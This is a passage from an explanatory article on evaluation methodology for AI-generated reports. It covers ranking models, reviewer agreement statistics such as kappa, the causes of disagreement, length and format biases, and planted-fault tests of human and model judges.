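A designer can decide in advance which result answers the study's question, though no formula removes the conflict between them. If the aim is to learn which response reviewers prefer, the designer should use their overall verdicts and keep the dimension verdicts only for diagnosis. If the aim is to find out which response is better on most dimensions, the designer should use the count by dimension and not describe it as the reviewers' preference. In either case, the designer can publish both results and send pairs where they conflict to an expert. A developer who wants to improve response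 A can use the dimension verdicts whatever the overall result, since they show that its evidence and warrants need work.

### Ranking several models

A simple win rate is enough to rank models when each is compared with every other equally often, as in ReportLogic. On Arena, models face different opponents, and beating a strong one should count for more. The Bradley–Terry formula accounts for this by predicting a model's chance of winning as its own strength divided by the sum of both models' strengths.

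Suppose reviewers compare models X, Y and Z, with 30 verdicts per pair and no ties. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these invented results exactly:

| Pair | Verdicts | Predicted share for the first model |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 20 to 10 | 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% |
| Y and Z | 20 to 10 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 67% |
| X and Z | 24 to 6 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% |

Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions. Even if nobody had compared X with Z, the other two results would imply that X should beat Z 80% of the time.

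Ties need a rule of their own, because the formula has no place for them. Suppose that X had instead beaten Y 15 times and lost 5 times, with 10 ties:

| Treatment of ties | X's share | Strength of X relative to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 15 of 20, or 75% | 3.0 |
| Count half a win for each model | 20 of 30, or 67% | 2.0 |
| Count each tie as two verdicts, one for each model | 25 of 40, or 62.5% | 1.7 |

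Ocampo and colleagues used the last of these rules when they ranked arguments. Zhao and colleagues left ties out of their win rates. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) warns that leaving out ties makes differences between models look easier to detect than they are. Ties are most frequent between closely matched models, so leaving them out discards much of the evidence that the models are close.

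Circular preferences are a more basic difficulty, and a single consistent reviewer can produce them by counting dimensions. Suppose the reviewer ranks the models' responses like this:

| Dimension | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global coherence | X | Y | Z |
| Evidence | Y | Z | X |
| Warrants | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on two of the three dimensions, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. If every reviewer judged the responses this way, X would always beat Y, Y would always beat Z, and Z would always beat X. The Bradley–Terry model would still give all three the same strength and predict an even split for every pair. The published ranking would show a three-way tie, which would not help a developer choose between X and Y.

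The designer can detect this problem by comparing the predicted share with the actual share for each pair, and can then publish a separate ranking for each dimension. In this example, those separate rankings contain no cycle. A priority order would also prevent the cycle, but it would ignore most of the dimensions.

Automated judges also produce cycles. Jahan and colleagues took sets of three answers in which two verdicts implied the third, and checked whether the judge's third verdict followed. It did not follow in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Random verdicts would have failed about half the time.

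### An overall verdict on the bus responses

This table lists the verdicts on the two bus responses and applies two sets of weights. The first set weights all eight dimensions equally. The second doubles the weight of the three that most affect whether a reader can find and follow the answer, which a city might want for a page that answers residents' questions.

| Dimension | Better response | Equal weights | Reader-first weights |
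|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | A, slightly | 1 | 2 |
| Global coherence | A, slightly | 1 | 2 |
| Internal consistency | B, clearly | 1 | 1 |
| Concept introduction | A, clearly | 1 | 2 |
| Local coherence | B, slightly | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence | B, slightly | 1 | 1 |
| Warrants | B, clearly | 1 | 1 |
| Qualifiers and counterpoints | B, clearly | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **B wins 5 to 3** | **A wins 6 to 5** |

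A priority order that began with task alignment would also choose A, on the strength of a slight lead.

B's win under equal weights is more secure than A's win under the reader-first weights. A's lead on global coherence was small enough to call a tie, and without those two points A would lose 5 to 4 under the reader-first weights. If a clear lead counts twice as much as a slight one, B wins 8 to 4 under equal weights and ties A at 8 under the reader-first weights.

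For a councillor who has to defend the decision, B is the better response. Its unexplained term is easy to look up, and the argument doesn't depend on it. A's faults affect the recommendation itself, because the councillor would not know whether free buses cost $4 million or $6 million a year, or why they would reduce traffic.

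## How far reviewers agree, and why they disagree

Another reviewer could weigh the same faults in the bus responses differently and prefer A. Anyone who runs a comparison needs to know how often reviewers disagree in this way, and why. Agreement figures don't explain why reviewers disagree, and kappa can be misleading even as a measure of how often they do.

### How the spread of verdicts affects kappa

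Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how evenly reviewers use the available verdicts. Suppose two reviewers compare 100 pairs of reports for internal consistency and give the same verdict on 90. If each reviewer used A, B and tie equally often, chance agreement would be one third and kappa would be 0.85. But suppose most of the reports contain no contradiction, so each reviewer calls a tie on 90 pairs and splits the other ten evenly between A and B. Chance agreement is then 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815, and

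kappa = (0.90 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.46

*AdversaBench* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this paradox of high agreement and low kappa in 1990. The gap between the two can be extreme. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels, nearly all of which were "correct", but kappa was only 0.067. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of the form of legal summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11.

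*RupeeBias* (2026) avoids the problem with a prevalence-adjusted kappa:

(*k* × raw agreement − 1) / (*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the number of possible verdicts. The formula sets chance agreement at 1/*k* no matter how people voted, so it gives 0.85 for the 100 pairs in both cases.

But this version adds no information to raw agreement, and it hides disagreement that ordinary kappa reflects. In the example with many ties, the reviewers both called a tie on 85 pairs and chose the same winner on five. On the other ten, only one of them saw a difference. So they agreed on only five of the 15 pairs where at least one of them preferred a report. Those 15 pairs matter most if the rubric is meant to catch contradictions, so the ordinary kappa of 0.46 is a fair warning that the reviewers often disagree about them.

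*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives raw agreement alongside chance-corrected figures. A study should also publish how often reviewers used each verdict, because a low kappa is hard to interpret without it.

### The rise in ReportLogic's kappa

Zhao and colleagues don't publish the distribution of verdicts for ReportLogic, but their agreement figures imply a level of chance agreement. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

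chance agreement = (raw agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

Without a rubric, this is (0.7011 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.53. With fixed definitions, it is (0.7873 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.36.

| Condition | Implied chance agreement | Published kappa | Kappa if chance agreement had stayed at 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Fixed definitions | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Instance-specific items | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

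The fixed definitions raised kappa by 0.30, but the rise would have been only 0.18 if chance agreement had stayed the same. Prevalence-adjusted kappa rose by even less, from 0.55 to 0.68. Reviewers agreed with each other more when they used a rubric, since raw agreement rose by almost nine percentage points, but the published kappas make the improvement look larger than it was.

The reports probably don't explain the fall in chance agreement, because the reviewers apparently judged the same pairs under every condition. The reviewers may have called fewer ties without a rubric. If they call a tie 20% of the time and split the rest evenly between A and B, chance agreement is 0.36, as it was with fixed definitions. If they never call a tie and split evenly, it is 0.50. To reach 0.53, they would also have to favor one side, for example by choosing A 62% of the time. But they would also reach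 0.53 if they called a tie about 70% of the time and split the rest evenly. We can't tell from the published figures which happened.

### Ties and comparisons between studies

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, with an overall kappa of 0.428. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) and science and technology (0.476) than for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348), which the researchers attribute to how verifiable each topic is. The experts chose between only two verdicts, and the interface put the reports in random order, so chance agreement should be close to 50% for every topic. On that assumption, raw agreement ranged from about 67% for the arts to 75% for law.

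The kappa of 0.428 is not directly comparable with ReportLogic's 0.37 or 0.71, because ReportLogic's reviewers could call a tie and these experts could not. An invented case shows how much the option to call a tie matters. Two reviewers judge 100 pairs. They choose the same winner on 60 and opposite winners on 10, and both call a tie on 10. On the remaining 20, only one of them calls a tie. Overall, they choose response A as often as response B.

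| Treatment of ties | Pairs counted | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a tie as a third verdict | 100 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Force a choice, so that reviewers guess instead of calling a tie | 100 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drop every pair on which someone called a tie | 70 | 86% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The reviewers have the same opinions in all three rows. Dropping ties makes them look most reliable because it removes the pairs they found hardest to decide.

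The two studies also chose their pairs differently. The research-report study kept the two best reports for each query to make the comparisons difficult. Even good reviewers will agree less on such pairs than on pairs with an obvious winner.

The treatment of ties also affects comparisons between groups of reviewers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analyzed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each of 10,461 pairs of responses. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so Jha needed a rule for determining the experts' verdict on those pairs. Experts and crowdworkers favored opposite responses on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule. No rule was needed for the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, and the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these.

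### Why reviewers disagree

*Diverging Preferences* examines samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and a similar dataset, HelpSteer2, and sorts the causes of disagreement into ten types, in four groups: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors in the responses. A dispute could have several causes. The most common was length, which contributed to 38% of the disputes in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response had 356 words while the other had 53. Format contributed to 20% and 32% of the disputes respectively, unclear tasks to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%.

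The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than reviewers' mistakes. This is plausible, but the percentages are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, and their list has no category for a careless reviewer. If someone skimmed both responses and guessed, the researchers would probably attribute the disagreement to length or format, since most pairs differ in both. In a comparison of logic, preferring a response for its length is also a mistake, because the rubric didn't ask about length.

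In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers disagree about the separate criteria or about how to combine them. They looked at MultiPref pairs in which one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and predicted that this response would win overall. When they used a reviewer's own scores, the prediction contradicted that reviewer's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of other reviewers, it contradicted the verdict in 28.8%. The gap was similar when they used a single other reviewer's scores, so averaging did not cause it.

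Reviewers were therefore almost always consistent with themselves, but they scored the criteria differently from one another, so a rule for weighing the criteria would not have resolved their disputes. They may have been less consistent than the 0.6% suggests, because reviewers with a favorite response may have scored every criterion in its favor.

In other cases, the rubric does not determine which answer is better. Pan and colleagues give the example of two answers to "How can I get to campus?" One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, and the other briefly recommends a single option. With one set of weights the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and with another it loses by the same margin. If the rubric allows both sets, two reviewers can apply it correctly and still disagree. Stating a priority in the rubric would help them agree, but more training would not.

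Almost any group of judges will disagree about some texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagreed with people mostly on the texts where people disagreed with each other. Small changes to the instructions also changed most models' answers more on those texts than on others. This suggests that the text or the instructions are often ambiguous, although a difficult text with one correct answer could produce the same pattern.

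Reviewers also differ in what they know. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tests ways of labeling pairs of responses, including pairs about mathematics and programming, against labels that people had verified. People working alone matched 81% of the verified labels in one set of results and 76% in another, while people working with language models matched 87% and 77%. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to objective tasks, where models with tools are good at checking facts.

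The remedy depends on the cause, as these possible disputes over the bus responses show:

| Cause | Possible dispute | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | One reviewer thinks the user cares about traffic, another about the city's budget | State the user's aim, or tell reviewers to accept either reading |
| Differing tastes | One likes A's headings, another likes B's continuous prose | Tell reviewers to leave format out of the verdict on logic |
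| Differing knowledge | A transport planner doesn't notice that B leaves "farebox recovery" unexplained | Describe the intended reader, and reassign pairs that are outside a reviewer's expertise |
| Carelessness | One misses that A gives two different costs | Use practice pairs, repeated pairs and more than one reviewer |
| Unclear criterion | One compares the arguments about traffic, another those about fairness | Rewrite the item and have reviewers judge the pair again |

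Verdicts alone don't show which cause led reviewers to disagree. In the research-report study, each expert also wrote one to three sentences about the main reason for their choice. A note such as "A explains why free buses are fair" would show that the reviewer had compared a different argument and that the item needs rewriting.

Repeating some pairs helps distinguish carelessness from a difference in standards. A few weeks after the original comparison, the organizer gives reviewers some of the same pairs with the responses in the opposite order. If a reviewer repeats 95% of their own verdicts but matches colleagues on only 70%, the reviewers probably apply different standards. If the reviewer repeats only 72%, carelessness is more likely, or the responses may be almost equally good.

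Han and Kim separate disagreement among automated judges in a similar way. They report how much one judge varies between runs, and how much judges differ within the same company and across companies. For people, the corresponding comparisons would be one reviewer on two occasions, reviewers with the same training, and reviewers with different backgrounds.

### Selecting and training reviewers

For ReportLogic, Zhao and colleagues recruited 25 reviewers with experience in analytical writing and in evaluating logic. They gave the reviewers written definitions, decision rules for each dimension, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable judgments for every possible verdict. Such examples help because two people can accept the same definition of a warrant and still disagree about whether a given sentence provides one.

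In the research-report study, each expert had an interview and then judged 20 practice pairs for which the researchers had agreed on the answers. Experts had to match at least 80% of those answers and then discuss their results with the lead reviewer before they could start.

A test of 20 pairs can exclude people who guess, but it cannot measure skill precisely. If the pass mark is 16, someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing. A reviewer who matches the researchers on 70% of pairs in the long run has a 24% chance of passing, and one who matches them on 85% has a 17% chance of failing. The discussion afterwards may be more useful than the score, since it can reveal that a reviewer has misunderstood a criterion.

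The study also checked the experts while they worked:

- One pair in 20 had a known answer, and experts whose accuracy on these pairs fell below 80% had to stop and retrain.
- The researchers flagged any verdict that took under three minutes, since they expected a pair to take 10 to 15.
- Experts could judge no more than 30 pairs a day.
- The lead reviewer checked 2% of the finished pairs and all those on which an expert reported low confidence.

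Scoring reviewers against known answers also has a weakness, because it rewards agreement with whoever wrote the answers. If the researchers misjudged a practice pair, a careful expert would lose a point for being right. The researchers reduced this risk by discussing the practice pairs at length before settling on the answers.

Even with these precautions, raw agreement was only 71.4%. The study deliberately used difficult pairs and had no untrained group for comparison, so training may still have helped. But a designer should not expect training to remove most disagreement.

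Careful reviewing is also expensive. At about $28 per instance, reviewing ReportLogic's 1,572 pairs cost roughly $44,000 if that fee covered all three reviewers, or $132,000 if each reviewer received it.

The adjudicator who settled ReportLogic's disputed cases saw the reviewers' reasons and could choose a verdict or note which criterion decided the case. A verdict alone settles only one pair, but these notes can help improve an unclear rubric item.

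An adjudicated verdict is still one person's judgment, and it is more reliable than the reviewers' verdicts only if the adjudicator is better informed or more careful. A designer should calculate agreement before any discussion or adjudication, as *RupeeBias* does, because agreement afterwards mostly shows that the procedure produced a decision.

### What a majority vote can correct

Using several reviewers reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Suppose a pair has one correct winner, reviewers cannot call a tie, and each reviewer is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority of three is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

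0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

The majority of five reviewers is right 90% of the time, about five percentage points more than with three reviewers, and costs two thirds more. If an item is so confusing that each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of three lowers accuracy to 35%.

The research-report study calls its experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on the majority verdicts, but a majority is usually more reliable than one reviewer. By the same arithmetic, if the experts' errors were independent and all pairs equally hard, 71.4% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 83% of the time and the majority of three about 92%. Another equally good expert would match the majority on about 78% of pairs, and a perfect judge would match it on about 92%. The 65.7% accuracy of the study's best automated method therefore leaves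 more room for improvement than the 71.4% bound suggests.

A majority vote cannot correct errors that all the reviewers share. Suppose one pair in five contains a flaw that misleads every reviewer, such as a missing step that they all fill in without noticing. If each reviewer is right on 93.75% of the remaining pairs, with errors independent of the other reviewers' errors, each is still right on 75% of all pairs.

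| | Independent errors | Some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is right | 75% | 75% |
| Two reviewers agree | 62.5% | 91% |
| The majority of three is right | 84% | 79% |
| The majority of five is right | 90% | 80% |

A group of reviewers with the shared errors would be right at most 80% of the time, however large the group. But its members agree much more often than reviewers with independent errors, so a designer who looked only at agreement would choose the worse group.

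*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports something similar among automated judges. Three leading language models wrote sophisticated critiques but based their scores on shared surface features. Giving them the same rubric structure alone restored 62% of their total agreement. People with the same background and training can share blind spots too. ReportLogic's highly educated reviewers, for example, may all have followed a passage that would confuse a city councillor. Adding reviewers from the intended readership would reveal more of these errors than adding more specialists.

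### Keeping disagreement or resolving it

So far, disagreement has mostly been treated as a problem to reduce. Supporters of perspectivism argue that different judgments of the same text can be valid, so a dataset should preserve them all. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) makes the general case that disagreement can reflect diverse views and contain useful information.

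Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, apply this view to judgments of arguments. They reviewed 103 datasets and found that only 24 included each person's judgments. With the others, researchers can't tell whether a minority consistently judged arguments differently. A majority vote can also exclude an underrepresented group's views entirely.

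Romberg and colleagues then compared three groups of people who had rated the same 304 debate posts: the experts from the earlier study, students new to the field, and crowdworkers. For overall quality, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.44 among the experts, 0.23 among the students and 0.14 among the crowdworkers. When they combined the experts with the students, agreement was only 0.13. The experts' average ratings were almost unrelated to the students', so a model that predicted the students' ratings perfectly would predict the experts' badly.

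These results show that the choice of reviewers matters, but not that each group has a valid perspective of its own. If the crowdworkers had a common standard, they should agree with each other more than with outsiders, but agreement rose slightly, to 0.18, when Romberg and colleagues added the experts to the crowdworkers. They acknowledge that they did not separate legitimate differences from errors, but argue that low agreement among the experts, who had developed the criteria themselves, is a sign of subjectivity. It could also mean that the criteria were vague.

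Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, resolved disagreement instead. Five crowdworkers judged each of 1,176 pairs of an argument and a context, on questions such as whether the context justified the argument's emotional appeal. Chen and Eger kept the judgments of the three workers in each batch who agreed most with the others, and used the majority verdict. They had a practical reason to resolve disagreement, since the task was demanding and each worker therefore judged at most 20 pairs, too few to distinguish a personal standard from reactions to particular pairs.

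With this method, agreement no longer measures reliability, because keeping the three most similar people out of five will usually raise agreement even if all five are guessing. Agreement was still low after the selection, with a kappa of 0.275 on which emotion an argument appealed to.

Romberg and colleagues object to excluding people for disagreeing with their peers, because doing so treats diversity as error. Their objection is convincing when the only evidence against a reviewer is that the others disagreed. It doesn't apply to a reviewer who repeatedly misjudges pairs with clear answers or contradicts their own earlier verdicts, because that is separate evidence of carelessness.

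Whether the designer of a rubric on logic should resolve a disagreement or preserve it can depend on what the reviewers disagree about. If one reviewer notices that a report's household shares add up to 106% and another misses it, only the first is right about the report's consistency, and the designer should resolve the disagreement. But if a planner and a councillor disagree about whether a response explains enough, they may both be right about what they need. A rubric that specifies the councillor as the reader can settle the verdict, but the planner's verdict remains useful to a developer who also wants to serve planners.

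The designer should keep all the individual verdicts in either case, because nobody can recover them from the majority verdict.

How much disagreement matters also depends on what the verdicts are for. When Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref, the experts' and crowdworkers' verdicts produced the same order, because most differences canceled out over thousands of pairs. The match depended partly on having so few models. Jha estimates that changing the group of reviewers would have a 28% chance of moving at least one model in a ranking of six, but an 86% chance in a ranking of ten. A developer who trains a model on the verdicts, or uses them to check an automated judge, relies on each pair separately and cannot count on the differences to cancel out.

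## Whether reviewers judge the logic, and whether criteria help

A habit that all reviewers share does not cancel out over many pairs, as differences between them can. For example, if they all judge evidence by choosing the longer report, they will agree on every pair. Only pairs in which the shorter report has the better evidence would reveal the habit.

### Length, format, tone and position

People tend to prefer longer responses. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, the preferred responses were 8.7% to 19.4% longer than the rejected ones for general, scientific and programming tasks, and 3.6% longer for multilingual tasks. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages and asks about one criterion at a time, found this preference most often in Hindi, where annotators comparing responses for relevance chose the longer one 85.6% of the time.

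These figures don't show that length decided the verdicts, because a longer response may contain more of what the user needs. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this more directly. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 words or about 50, sometimes with deliberate factual or language errors, and then had people choose between the answers. Some 100-word answers contained about three major factual errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day as a remedy for stress. Crowdworkers still rated these answers above correct ones half as long.

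The crowdworkers' ratings (1025 and 970) imply the long, wrong answer would win about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Among the study's 20 experts, the short, correct answer would win about 69% of the time. The answers came from a 2023 model, but there is little reason to think readers have changed since.

Responses with more formatting also tend to win. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined 137,113 votes on compar:IA, the French government's arena. In conversations with a single question, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning. For two otherwise even responses, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The corresponding increases in odds were 11.1% for headings and 9.0% for lists. In longer conversations, the figure for bold text fell to 7.4%. The statistical model includes only formatting, so the association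 with bold text may reflect length or better content.

There is less evidence on tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of reward models, the programs that learn to predict human preferences, on pairs of responses that differed in one feature, such as structure, jargon or vagueness. The gap was smallest for structure, at about 15 percentage points, and exceeded 50 points for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favored more than people did. So technical vocabulary may affect people's choices less than it affects the models' choices. But a response can be full of jargon and still sound unsure, so the experiment doesn't establish how people react to a confident tone.

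The order of the responses also matters, though the human evidence is inconsistent. Wu and Aji found that experts leaned toward the second answer, but they describe the crowdworkers as almost unbiased in one passage and as clearly preferring the first answer in another. If all reviewers see a pair in the same order, a shared preference for the second response will raise agreement without improving the verdicts. This is easy to control by randomizing the order for each reviewer. The preference then becomes noise, which lowers agreement but favors neither response.

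### Testing judges with planted faults

Good reports are often long and tidy as well, so it is hard to tell from ordinary pairs which quality a judge responded to. An experimenter can separate them by editing a report so that either its logic or its appearance changes. Zhao and colleagues did this with the 300 reports they sampled. One kind of edit damages a single dimension, as in the reports on open banking and distributed ledgers. The other kind leaves the argument alone and changes only how it looks:

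| Edit to appearance | What changes |
|---|---|
| Length | The report repeats its points in other words |
| Structure | It gains headings, numbering and signposts |
| Qualifier wording | It gains stronger hedges and stock remarks about limitations, but no new conditions |
| Evidence labels | It lists its existing statements as "evidence" |
| Causal display | It rewrites implied links in the form "because … therefore" |

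Gemini 2.5 Pro made the edits. The annotators who screened them also checked that edits to appearance added no claims or evidence. Each change had to be noticeable but not absurd, and the rest of the text had to stay close to the original. Automated judges then compared each edited report with its original.

The main measure is how often the edit fools the judge, which Zhao and colleagues call the attack success rate. For a damaged report, the judge is fooled if it prefers the damaged version or calls a tie on the damaged dimension, because the original is better. For a change in appearance, a tie is the right answer, so the judge is fooled only if it prefers the edited version.

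The two rates are not comparable because a tie counts as being fooled by damage but not as being fooled by appearance. A judge that always called a tie would be fooled by damage every time and by appearance never. One that chose at random among A, B and tie would be fooled 67% of the time by damage and 33% of the time by appearance.

The other measure is whether the penalty stays on the damaged dimension. OpenAI's o3 was the best at confining its penalties, but it relatively often missed weakened warrants and broken links between sentences. Qwen-3-Max was the worst at confining them but missed damage much less often. A developer could rely on Qwen-3-Max to detect a flaw and on o3 to identify its type, provided o3 had detected it. DeepSeek-V3 did badly on both measures.

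Among the edits to appearance, added length fooled the judges most consistently. Headings and evidence labels had some effect, and extra hedges had the least. The judges were using instance-specific items, so detailed criteria evidently don't make a judge immune to length. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat this test without criteria, so it is unclear whether the items reduced the effect.

Some of these edits may change more than appearance. One original has a sentence about several forces transforming finance, followed by one that calls the present period a fundamental departure from the slower changes of the late twentieth century. The edited version begins the second sentence with "Because these forces are acting together rather than in isolation", which adds a specific causal claim that a reader can question.

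Headings raise a similar difficulty. ReportLogic defines logical quality partly by how easily a reader can trace the analysis, and an accurate heading can make this easier, so a judge that prefers the version with headings may be applying the definition correctly. Repetition is a clearer test because repeating a claim gives the reader no new reason to accept it.

### The same test with people

All the judges in this experiment were language models. Running it with people would show whether reviewers notice a missing step, and whether length makes up for one. Response B to the bus query could supply the material. These are four versions of its remark about parking:

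| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Drivers respond more to the price of parking, because they pay it on every car trip. |
| Damaged | Drivers respond more to the price of parking. |
| Padded | Drivers respond more to the price of parking, because they pay it on every car trip. Since each trip by car means paying to park, it is the price of parking that affects drivers more. |
| Damaged and padded | Drivers respond more to the price of parking. In other words, it is the price of parking that has more effect on what drivers do. |

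The damaged version lacks only a warrant. Cutting the sentence about new riders who used to walk would hurt the argument more, but that sentence is also evidence, so the edit would damage two dimensions.

If reviewers saw an edited version next to the original, the difference would jump out at them. It is better to compare each version with response A and to use different reviewers each time. The experimenter then looks at how B's share of the verdicts changes. Invented results might look like this:

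| Version of B | B wins on warrants | B wins on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 60% |
| Damaged | 60% | 60% |
| Padded | 85% | 70% |
| Damaged and padded | 70% | 70% |

In this case, reviewers would have noticed the missing warrant and penalized B on the right dimension, since the damage lowered B's score by 15 points on warrants and not at all on evidence. But the padding would have raised B's score by ten points on each dimension, offsetting most of the damage. Agreement among the reviewers would not reveal the padding's effect.

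Damaging one clause in one response would prove little, so the experiment needs many queries and several kinds of damaging edits. Detecting a ten-point change reliably can take about 400 verdicts per version, or more if each reviewer gives several. The edits should vary in position and wording, or reviewers will learn to look for them.

### How closely model judges match people

Zhao and colleagues also trained an automated judge, LogicJudge. They started from an open model in the Qwen family and trained it on about 30,000 pairs of reports labeled by three other models (o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They used only pairs on which all three models agreed and the verdict stayed the same when the reports swapped order.

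LogicJudge chose the human reviewers' winner in both orders of presentation for 74.5% of pairs from research benchmarks, 75.0% from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, and 73.0% from Quora. Random guessing would score 25%, because both choices have to be right. The best of the 16 general-purpose models on each set reached 73.5%, 74.0% and 70.3%. On the 102 benchmark pairs, LogicJudge's lead over Qwen3-Max is a single pair. Its advantage is more that it does about equally well on all three sets, while GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 71% on Zhihu to 34% on Quora.

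These percentages concern only the overall winner, and the last stage of LogicJudge's training rewarded only a correct overall verdict in a readable format. They are therefore weak evidence for its verdicts on separate dimensions, although the comparison of language models by dimension relies on those verdicts. LogicJudge confined its penalties well in the planted-fault test, but length swayed it more than most other edits did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when two reports have the same logic, restatement makes one seem easier to trace, which leads LogicJudge to prefer it.

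Other model judges also favor longer responses, and scoring by criteria doesn't prevent it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions and also scored them with a rubric. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points in the rubric score. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators called a tie and a model did not, the model chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. The models also favored the first response on every criterion.

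Dividing a rubric into more parts may not help either. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, had models score single texts, including argumentative essays. Models that read one whole rubric came closest to the expert scores, and splitting it into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. That result concerns scores rather than comparisons, and models can agree with people on the order of texts while giving different scores. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, compared models' ratings of 631 debate speeches with those of 15 people per speech. Strong models ordered the speeches much as people did but gave them lower marks.

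Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The researcher estimates how often the model's answer is at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator's, judged, for example, by how close each is to the majority. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one model passed. The test is stricter than quoting an agreement figure, but it still uses human judgments as the standard, so if all the annotators prefer longer responses, a model that does the same can pass.

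### Free comparison and scores by criteria

*JudgmentBench* seems to show that people judge better without criteria. Its right answer is the level of quality each text was meant to have, rather than other people's judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote texts at three intended levels for each of 30 legal tasks, such as finding contradictions in trial documents or explaining a merger agreement to a client. The prompt listed six qualities, among them analytical depth, clear reasoning and nuance, and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate".

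The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. On some tasks they scored one text at a time against criteria that legal experts had written for that task. On others they read two texts and chose the better one without using the criteria. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

| | Free comparison | Scores by criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
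| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the text with the higher intended level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For each task, the rank correlation is 1 if the pooled judgments put the three levels in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighboring levels change places, and −1 if the order is reversed. The table gives the average over all tasks.

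The correlations differ far more than the win rates because they pool many lawyers' judgments. Each pair of levels on a task received 17 comparisons on average. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 is right 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only 64% of the time, so pooling widens the gap from 13 points to 29.

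Whether comparison saves time depends on the number of texts. Three texts make three pairs, but eight make 28. At these speeds, comparing all 28 pairs would take 54 minutes, while scoring the eight texts would take 38. This helps explain why Popp and colleagues found comparison so much slower with eight texts. Their participants also answered questions about the same named qualities under both methods, while the lawyers answered one question when comparing and used a list of up to 26 criteria when scoring.

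Length complicates the result much more. The text with the higher intended level was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so always picking the longer text would have far outscored the lawyers. To find out how much length mattered, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 of their pairs. The excellent text stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new, longer version of the weaker one at the same intended level. If the excellent text had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 1,800, which reversed the difference in length.

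The excellent text's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers divided its original advantage into a part that goes with length and a remainder, here called quality, on the assumption that being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it:

0.703 = 0.5 + quality + length

0.437 = 0.5 + quality − length

Half the difference between the two win rates gives 13.3 points for length, which leaves 7.0 points for quality. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a wide margin of error (44% to 94%).

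This calculation implies a win rate of 57.0% for texts of equal length, only 2.8 points above the 54.2% for scores by criteria. Much of free comparison's lead could therefore be due to length, though the two figures come from different sets of judgments and length may have influenced the scores too.

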